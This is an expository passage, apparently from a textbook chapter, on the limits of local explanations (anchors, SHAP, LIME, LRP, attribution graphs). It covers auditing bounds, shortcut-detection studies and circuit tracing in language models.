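For anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision. In an example from census income data, Dasgupta and colleagues generated two anchors for the same man, whose predicted income was at most $50,000. The anchor generated with a precision threshold of 0.5 applied to 7,438 people in the test data, of whom 7,049 (95%) got the same prediction. The anchor generated with a threshold of 0.95 applied to 1,690 people, of whom 1,655 (98%) got the same prediction. Raising the threshold increased precision by three percentage points but reduced coverage by more than three quarters.

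SHAP is perfectly consistent. An input's SHAP values add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction, so two inputs with identical values must have the same prediction. This is weak evidence that SHAP's explanations are good, because a method that always assigned the whole difference to the first feature would also be perfectly consistent. Sufficiency is harder to define for SHAP, because it isn't clear when one applicant's SHAP values apply to another.

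Dasgupta and colleagues estimate consistency from a sample by comparing each input with the others that share its explanation, and sufficiency by comparing it with the others to which its explanation applies. If there are none, the input counts as a failure, so the estimates can be far too low when explanations rarely repeat. They tested a method that explains a film review by highlighting every word. Its true consistency and sufficiency are both 1, but both estimates were 0 because no two reviews were the same. They prove that no estimator can avoid this problem when every explanation is different, because two methods can give identical explanations on any finite sample even though one has a consistency and sufficiency of 1 and the other of 0.5.

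Making explanations coarser produces more matches. On the census data, the estimated consistency of SHAP was 0.02 with the original values and 0.95 after heavy rounding. It was 0.15 when only the order of the features was kept, which is what many readers take from a SHAP chart. The low figure could mean that people with the same ranking got different predictions, or that few people in the sample had the same ranking.

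The results also depend on the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two groups with different proportions of high earners, anchors were the most consistent of four methods in one group, while SHAP was the most consistent in the other. A lender would therefore need to repeat the test if its applicants changed.

### Auditing explanations from a sample

People who receive explanations may not trust the provider. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers a company that screens job applicants with a model and explains each decision. The company controls both the model and the explanations, so it could make its decisions look fairer than they are. Applicants could check for this by pooling the decisions and explanations they received.

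In their framework, an explanation of $x$ consists of a region $R_x$ around $x$ and a simple classifier $g_x$ that should match the model there. For an anchor, the region is a box and the classifier gives everything inside it the same label. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat gradients and LIME as linear classifiers that implicitly apply within a small ball. The local loss is the classifier's error rate in the region:

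$$L(x) = \Pr\bigl[g_x(x') \ne f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\bigr].$$

For an anchor, the loss is one minus the precision. A low loss means little without knowing the coverage of $R_x$, because a region containing only $x$ always allows a loss of zero. A method's locality, $\lambda$, is the smallest coverage it gives to any input.

The auditor receives $n$ randomly drawn inputs with their predictions and explanations, but can't choose the inputs. The aim is to estimate how many explanations are bad, meaning the share of inputs whose local loss is at least some limit $\gamma$. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the relative margin of error allowed around $\gamma$, and $\epsilon_2$ the error allowed in the estimated share. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor will probably succeed with a sample of size

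$$n \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}.$$

They also prove a lower bound. Write $\epsilon$ for the larger of $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$. For any auditor, there is some model and some set of explanations with locality $\lambda$ for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if

$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}},$$

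where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. When $\epsilon$ is small, the exponent is close to 1, so both bounds grow roughly as $1/\lambda$.

An auditor can test an explanation only with inputs that fall in its region. If the narrowest region covers a fraction $\lambda$ of inputs, a sample of $n$ contains about $n\lambda$ inputs from that region. Estimating one local loss to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 100 inputs in the region, so the auditor needs a sample of about 1,000 if the coverage is 10%, and 100,000 if it is 0.1%.

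An auditor who samples only one input in each region cannot tell how many explanations are bad, even by combining results from many regions. Suppose an explanation is bad if its local loss exceeds 15%. If every explanation has a loss of 10%, none are bad. If half have a loss of 0 and half have a loss of 20%, half are bad. In both cases, the auditor sees an error in 10% of regions on average.

With two inputs per region, the auditor could tell the cases apart, because both inputs would be errors in 1% of regions in the first case and 2% in the second. The proof of the lower bound uses more complicated mixtures of losses, which the auditor can't tell apart without many inputs per region. The number of inputs needed per region grows as the allowed error $\epsilon$ shrinks.

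### The concentric spheres

In practice, the size of the region where an explanation holds depends on the model and the explanation method. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example where linear explanations must either be inaccurate or hold only in an extremely small region. The data have $d$ features and lie on three concentric spheres. The middle sphere has a radius of 1, and the others are slightly smaller and slightly larger. An input is equally likely to be on any of them. The model labels inputs on the middle sphere −1 and inputs on the other two +1.

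Suppose a method explains a point on the outer sphere with a linear classifier that applies within a ball. By the theorem, either the classifier is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 11 features, that limit is 1 input in 59,049. An auditor would need a sample of about 5.9 million inputs to expect 100 in a region of that size.

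A linear classifier's flat boundary cannot follow the curved spheres. Suppose each point on the middle sphere is paired with the nearest point on one of the other spheres. The model gives the two points different labels, but they are so close together that the flat boundary rarely passes between them. The classifier therefore gives both points in most pairs the same label and gets one of them wrong. The proof shows that it can get both points right in at most a third of the pairs, so it is wrong for at least a third of the paired points. These points make up at least half of the data in the ball, so the overall error is at least a sixth.

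One step in the published proof wrongly assumes that a circular patch extending 60 degrees from its centre covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of a sphere. With 11 features, that limit is 1/59,049, but the patch covers about 5%. The conclusion still holds in that case because the spheres are so close together. A patch that does cover 1/59,049 of a sphere extends about 24 degrees from its centre, and over that distance the surface curves away from a flat plane by 0.087, more than 37,000 times the gap between the middle and outer spheres.

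The example is artificial, and a different kind of explanation could easily describe the whole model, since the label depends only on the distance from the centre. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect real image models to have a similar problem. A saliency map is so specific to one photograph that its linear classifier would probably fail on almost any other. For images, Anchors keeps some patches of the photograph and overlays another picture on the rest, so its rules cover many composite images but almost no real ones. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check anchors on tables with few features. Anchors for one of the income models cover 10% of inputs on average, so finding 100 matching inputs would take a sample of only about 1,000.

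### What the bounds leave open

The lower bound is a worst case. The proof divides the inputs into boxes and randomly labels small parts of each box, which a trained model is unlikely to do. The proof's explanations also predict +1 everywhere, even for inputs that the model labels −1, whereas a real anchor always matches the prediction it explains. The theorem also doesn't apply to some kinds of data, including tables where every feature is yes/no.

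Locality can also make an audit look harder than it is, because locality depends only on the narrowest explanation. An auditor could check the explanations with wide coverage and report how many were too narrow to test. Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Averages*, prove bounds that depend on how many separate regions there are. They measure this by the size of the largest set of inputs in which none lies in another's region. If this size is 50, at most 10% of inputs can have explanations with coverage of 0.1% or less. They say their results apply directly to auditing anchors, and agree that many small, separate regions make auditing hard.

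SHAP falls outside the framework because it specifies neither a region nor a classifier. The bounds therefore don't show that SHAP values are hard to audit.

The bound does not apply to an auditor who can run the model on chosen inputs, as in the random-pair test described earlier. About 100 test inputs in a region are enough to estimate the local loss there, however small the region's coverage. The auditor still needs realistic inputs, and if few real applicants fall in the region, testing invented ones may mainly show how the model handles unlikely people.

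Cryptography can also help when a company won't reveal its model. In *ExpProof* (2025), the company commits to a fixed set of model weights and explanation settings, then proves that it computed each LIME explanation correctly from them. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. This prevents the company from inventing explanations, but a correctly computed LIME explanation may still be inaccurate for similar inputs.

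Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that passing their test is necessary for trust but not sufficient. Suppose a hiring model rejects everyone over 55, and everyone in the data who left school before 1985 is over 55. The anchor "left school before 1985" would then have a precision of 100% on real applicants, even if the model never uses the school date. The explanation would pass the test without revealing that the model uses age. High precision supports predictions about similar applicants but doesn't prove that the model uses the features in the anchor.

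### Certifying a region

Günther and colleagues suggest that a provider could establish in advance where each explanation holds, instead of auditing explanations afterwards. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) observes that mature methods exist for certifying predictions but hardly any for certifying explanations. It proposes a statistical certificate for the operating conditions in which an explanation stays both faithful to the model and stable.

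Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, take an existing explanation and look for the largest cube around the input in which the explanation is accurate enough everywhere. Their algorithm runs the model on points in a cube, then tries a smaller cube if the explanation fails at any of those points and a larger one otherwise. One version concentrates its later tests near the points where the explanation has performed worst.

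The guarantee is probabilistic because the algorithm can't test every point. If an explanation fails in one ten-thousandth of a cube, a thousand uniformly random tests would miss the failure about 90% of the time, since $0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90$. Dhurandhar and colleagues' adaptive search can do better if accuracy falls gradually towards the failure, but an isolated failure remains hard to find.

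An explanation can also hold throughout its region without covering everyone who gets the same result. "No job" is enough for the earlier lender to refuse an applicant, but the lender also refuses some people with jobs. In *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) look for a region of inputs and a range of outputs such that the model's output falls in the range if and only if the input is in the region. For that lender, the region for approvals would be applicants with both a job and a guarantor.

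Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, provide a guarantee for linear explanations of models with yes/no features, coded as +1 and −1. Their explanation is a list of weights $w$, at most $k$ of them nonzero, that reproduces the prediction exactly, so $w \cdot x = f(x)$. It applies to every input $z$ with the same weighted total, $w \cdot z = w \cdot x$. They want the model's outputs for those inputs to be close to $f(x)$, and they call the average squared difference, divided by four, the relevance error. The fidelity error is the same average for the difference between $w \cdot z$ and $f(z)$, taken over all inputs near $x$. They prove that

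$$\text{relevance error} \le (1 + e^{-\sigma})^k \times \text{fidelity error},$$

where a larger $\sigma$ means that the nearby inputs are more like $x$.

The factor comes from the chance that a nearby input matches $x$ on all $k$ features in the explanation, which is $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$. Any such input has the same weighted total as $x$, so the explanation applies to at least this share of nearby inputs. Even if these inputs accounted for all of the fidelity error, their average error would be at most the fidelity error divided by that share.

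In tests on classification and regression tasks, Koriche and colleagues' explanations consistently had a lower relevance error than LIME's. Their guarantee limits the relevance error to a multiple of the fidelity error, and the multiple is larger when the guarantee covers inputs that differ more from the original. With five features in the explanation and $\sigma = 0$, which gives every combination of feature values equal weight, the multiple is 32, so a fidelity error of 3% guarantees only that the relevance error is at most 96%. With $\sigma = 3$, the multiple falls to about 1.28 and the limit to about 4%. But each feature then has less than a 5% chance of changing, so for an applicant with 20 features, the average nearby input differs in only about one feature.

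## Finding a model's shortcut from a few explained predictions

A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Test data often contain the same cue, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, so a model that relies on it can score well in tests and then fail elsewhere. Local explanations are well suited to finding shortcuts, one of their best-known uses, because the analyst only has to show that the model uses the cue, and a single prediction can be enough.

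People often go further and conclude that the model usually relies on the cue, or that a model with sensible-looking explanations has no shortcuts. Both claims need much more evidence than a few explained predictions provide.

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from their classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism. In one post, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. This was a clue, but the evidence of a wider problem came from the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the posts and 99% of those were about atheism.

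### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then fitted a logistic regression to features from an early layer of Inception, Google's pre-trained image network. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

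Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

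| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the two mistakes were already strong clues, and 12 students had suspected the snow before seeing any explanation. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Nobody judged a good classifier, so the experiment can't show how often explanations raise false alarms. The evidence that the classifier generally relied on snow came from its predictions on the 60 further photographs, not from the explanations.

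### Horses and a source tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut that nobody had deliberately introduced. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model, on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both models recognised horses accurately.

To explain the predictions, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's output among the pixels by working backwards through its layers. In a neural network, if neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$ and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution it received from neuron $i$, then neuron $i$ gets

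$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

A neuron with a relevance of 6 that received contributions of 2 and 1 would pass back relevance scores of 4 and 2. The pixels' scores add up to the model's output, and analysts display them as a heatmap.

For one horse photograph, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" prediction weakened considerably, but the network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's label changed from "car" to "horse". They compare the classifier to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's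 reactions.

The two Ferrari pictures differ only in the tag, so they prove that the classifier uses it, even without a heatmap. The researchers used the heatmap to find what to edit. An analyst who explained the prediction for one random horse photograph would have had an 80% chance of picking one without a tag, and would have needed 14 photographs for a 95% chance of including a tagged one.

To search a whole data set, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters heatmaps in four steps:

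1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and shape, which makes them faster to compare.
3. Group them by spectral clustering, a method that links similar heatmaps and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If there were four groups with no links between them, four eigenvalues would be zero and the fifth would be positive. Real groups are less separate, so the analyst looks for a large jump between one eigenvalue and the next.

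A person then inspects the groups. For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse photographs formed four groups: horses with riders, source tags in portrait-format pictures, source tags in landscape-format pictures, and hurdles or other riding scenery. The tagged photographs probably formed two groups because resizing pictures of different shapes puts the tag in different places. The paper describes the classifier as relying "mainly" on the tag, but roughly four fifths of the horse photographs have no tag, so the classifier must use something else for those.

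SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network that people had missed when looking through heatmaps for all 20 types of object. Pictures had to be square for the network, so the software added borders to photographs of other shapes. For aeroplanes, these borders were mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use them. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output. A little relevance at the edge of the picture is easier to overlook in one heatmap than in a whole group of them.

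Lapuschkin and colleagues also concluded from heatmaps that a network playing the video game Pinball completely ignored the flippers throughout the game. It scored points by nudging the table. The heatmaps are good evidence about the games it played, but they don't show what the network would do if the ball were heading straight for the flippers, a position its strategy might rarely produce.

After clustering, a person must still decide whether an unusual group reflects a shortcut or a legitimate way to recognise the object, as *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes. The paper also describes a version that clusters relevance scores from the network's internal layers instead of from the input pixels. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) cites more automated work that measures a model's reliance on a suspected shortcut by comparing its heatmaps with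 those of another model that predicts the shortcut.

### Highlighted watermarks that the model had not learned to use

A heatmap can highlight a cue that the model never learned to associate with either answer. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same 9,600 photographs, which differed only in how many had a translucent watermark. The table gives the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture:

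| Watermarks in the training data | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 80% of dogs and 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the networks in the first row had learned the watermark as a shortcut, and their performance dropped when the watermark stopped being informative. Yet five explanation methods, including two versions of LRP, highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network. Clark and colleagues divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while the type of training data explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced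 pictures similar to those from the explanation methods.

The heatmaps may have been correct. Networks trained without watermarks performed somewhat worse on pictures that had them, so the watermark did affect their outputs. But a watermark can affect a network's output without the network having learned to associate it with the label "dog". Clark and colleagues also used absolute values, which don't show whether the watermark counted for or against a label.

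They suggest that researchers reconsider earlier successes such as the horse tag, because a tag is visually striking as well as informative. The Ferrari test answers much of this concern for the horse tag, since adding the tag moved the prediction towards "horse". A heatmap alone would have been much weaker evidence.

### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

Researchers can measure how well explanations reveal shortcuts by planting one, checking that the model has learned it, and then examining the explanations. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put birds on a sky background and dogs on a bamboo forest background, then trained a network to tell them apart. When shown the backgrounds alone, the network labelled 97% of them with the matching animal. Most of the 15 explanation methods they tested gave the background a lot of importance.

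They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. With gradients and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for a model with a background shortcut. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most testers noticed that the shortcut model's heatmaps didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. The testers rejected other faulty models more firmly, mainly because the predictions were wrong. Checking predictions is little help in finding shortcuts, because a model can label a picture correctly for a bad reason.

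These testers saw pictures that contained the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the analyst doesn't know what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in pictures of dogs. For a cue $c$ that they had paired with class $j$, they measured reliance by

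$$\Pr\bigl[f(x \text{ with } c) = j \mid f(x) \ne j\bigr],$$

where $x$ is a picture without the cue. If adding the tag switched 90 of 100 such pictures to class $j$, the score would be 0.9. They counted a model as having the shortcut if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity on which identical pictures score 1. For the tag on hand X-rays, the averages were:

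| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged X-rays, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both on tagged X-rays | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both on untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Guided backpropagation is a modified form of the gradient. The first row shows that all four methods could highlight the tag when the X-ray contained it. In the second row, the two models' heatmaps are moderately similar even though only one relies on the tag. This agrees with Clark and colleagues' later results. With the blurred background, every method performed poorly, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

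The third row represents an analyst who has never seen a tagged X-ray. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown shortcut, but these numbers only partly support this. By the rule of thumb in their paper, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so three of the methods gave noticeably different heatmaps for the two models. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations detect unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may be effective. However, an analyst usually has only one model and no normal version to compare it with. Even if the heatmap of an untagged X-ray looks strange, it can't point to the tag, because the tag isn't in the image.

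*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found the same limitation with a patch planted in pictures of sheep. Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, could not reveal the shortcut when the misclassified picture lacked the patch. Searching for the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction did reveal it, because they were sheep with the patch. A heatmap that shows no shortcut is therefore poor evidence that a model has none, unless the analyst has reason to think the picture contains the relevant cue.

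The 2022 paper also included a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other uninformed. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same 5-point scale, with one of three kinds of explanation or none. Besides SmoothGrad, these were TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the analyst specifies, and influence functions, which find the training pictures that most affected it. The median ratings were:

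| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV results rejected the shortcut model. Explanations raised some doubt in the uninformed group, lowering its ratings of that model from 4 to 3. But 3 is a neutral rating, and influence functions led to the same rating for the normal model. TCAV's success also depended on someone having thought to test the right concept.

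Adebayo and colleagues recommend that an analyst who suspects a visible shortcut take pictures that contain it and explain the model's score for the class associated with it. To find out how often the shortcut matters, the analyst also needs to compare predictions across many inputs. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text by selecting examples that contain a cue but whose correct label differs from the one the cue suggests. If the model gives these examples the suggested label significantly more often than it does a control group without the cue, *UNMASK* tests the cue again with edited texts, because other words that often accompany the cue could cause the difference.

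This screening requires counterexamples, which become rarer as the shortcut gets stronger. In the religion data, 1,000 training posts would include about 220 with the word "Posting", and only about two of those would be about Christianity.

### How people generalise from local explanations

In the shortcut studies, people mainly had to notice something wrong. Predicting what a model will do with new inputs requires more knowledge of its general behaviour. Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help people do this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), using 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students studied 16 inputs with a model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations added and predicted the same new outputs again. In a second test, they saw one input and the model's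 prediction, then predicted its output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The models were right on half of the inputs, so students couldn't succeed just by guessing the correct label.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on film reviews and census income data, collecting 2,166 responses. With both tests combined, LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points (margin of error 9 points), from an average of about 71%. No other combination of method and data showed a clear improvement, and LIME's gain on film reviews was only 1 point. With ten such combinations, one success is more likely to arise by chance than it would be in a single test.

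Anchors improved accuracy on the census data by 5 points, which could easily be chance. In the earlier anchors study, students could answer "I don't know" when a rule didn't apply, but here they had to answer every question, even when the anchor didn't apply. For example, the model rated one review as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary", so the anchor gave no information about the new prediction, which was negative. LIME didn't help with this review either, because it gave tiny weights to the words that had changed and so didn't suggest that the prediction would flip.

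Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Higher ratings were not associated with more correct answers, though the study was too small to rule out a modest relationship. An explanation can therefore seem clear to someone without helping them predict what the model will do next.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) studied this kind of overconfidence directly. Participants, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online, acted as private lenders. A random forest predicted each applicant's risk of default from seven features. A table showed 16 applicants at a time, with each cell coloured by its SHAP value, and participants could load more applicants or invent their own.

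Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features and 7 meant also knowing how they interact. The online group's average rating was 4.33 after seeing predictions alone and rose to 4.75 with explanations. It hardly changed when they wrote down how the model worked and answered eight questions about its predictions, but fell to 3.64 after they saw their results. They had answered an average of 2.66 questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers, and their confidence had already fallen when they had to write down how the model worked. The study shows that people overestimated their understanding, but it can't show whether the explanations improved it, because everyone had seen SHAP values before taking the test.

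Six supervised participants thought aloud as they worked. One decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other features, then found an applicant for whom this wasn't true. Others assumed that a feature's effect always went in one direction, or remembered a striking combination of two features and missed a third that also mattered. Some couldn't tell whether an unusual case was an exception or part of a wider pattern.

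To correct such conclusions, *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes pairing explanations so that one supplies information the other leaves out. But in *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) found that giving people more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, didn't reliably correct their misunderstandings. They interviewed nine people about a neural network that assessed applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally understood what each local explanation showed, but when they wanted information that it didn't contain, they often invented an answer, for example by treating the shape of an ICE curve as evidence of how important the feature was.

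Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells the user why the current explanation can't answer their question before providing one that can. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation didn't support, for both SHAP values and ICE curves.

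## Explanations of a single prompt in language models

A language model takes a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can score the words of a prompt much as they score an applicant's income. But many want to know how the model arrives at its answer, so they score its internal units instead. In this section, a feature can be one of those units. Before generalising from one prompt to the whole model, researchers must then also work out what each unit represents, usually from a sample of texts.

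### A unit whose meaning changed with the data

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at which sentences most strongly activated individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, an older language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. The top sentences from novels described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets and bags. Someone who looked at only one of these data sets would have found a clear but misleading interpretation.

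Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that strongly activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that scored highest on a random mixture of all the neurons, so a clear pattern is weak evidence that a neuron encodes it.

BERT represents similar sentences by similar lists of numbers, and sentences from each data set cluster together. The highest-scoring sentences in one data set therefore tend to resemble each other, whichever neuron the researcher picks. Some patterns did carry over between data sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single data set, this happened for 23–30% of pairs of neurons and words. Only 5.9% of pairs showed a trend in the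 same direction in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several data sets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly follows this advice by using example texts from at least two collections.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features inside a model contributed to one output token on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, build these graphs. Their method extends one from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda).

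A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. A single neuron in an MLP layer often responds to many unrelated things, which makes these layers hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore begin by replacing the MLP layers with a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to reproduce the layers' outputs using features that are rarely active and easier to interpret. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token.

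The replacement model is only an approximation. When it stood in for a small 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's for 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt. They add an error term for whatever the transcoder missed, and they fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the original output for that prompt, but another prompt would need different corrections. They compare this to approximating a function near one point, as a gradient does.

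With these parts fixed, features affect each other linearly. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has weight $w_{s\to t}$, its contribution is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

The contributions to a feature add up to its total input. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. On a prompt where the "Texas" feature is inactive, it contributes nothing, even if the weight is the same.

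Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every contribution and scales the contributions to each node so that they add up to 1. It then measures a node's influence by multiplying the values along each path to the output and adding up the paths. Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from feature P and 40% from feature Q, and Q gets half of its input from P. The influence of P is then $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, and that of Q is 0.4. If $N$ is the matrix of scaled contributions, the influence between every pair of nodes is

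$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I.$$

Removing nodes with little influence typically makes the graph about ten times smaller but loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step.

Finally, the researchers test the graph by changing features in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained both a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" and a path through "Texas". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and led the model to name other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland changed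 the answer to "Sacramento".

These interventions, like pasting the source tag onto the Ferrari, are stronger evidence than the explanation that suggested them. They show that the model used an intermediate "Texas" step for this prompt, but not how often it answers such questions in two steps.

### Why one graph does not describe the general mechanism

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published cases "existence proofs" and acknowledge that these cases are a biased sample. For example, they found that the model sometimes chose a rhyming word before it began the line ending with that word. They found features for such planned words in about half the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

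An explanation that holds attention patterns fixed can leave out how the model chose its answer. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can affect the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher may need to know why those features were inactive, which usually requires comparing several prompts.

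Comparing graphs is difficult because many features are very specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Two prompts can therefore use the same mechanism through different features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the overlap between graphs gives only a lower bound on how far a mechanism generalises.

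"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" still draws some general conclusions, including that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" reasons in several internal steps. The Dallas example shows that the model can do this, but "routinely" is a claim about typical use. Examples selected from the prompts where the method worked can't establish that claim, because nobody knows how the model handled the prompts where the method failed.

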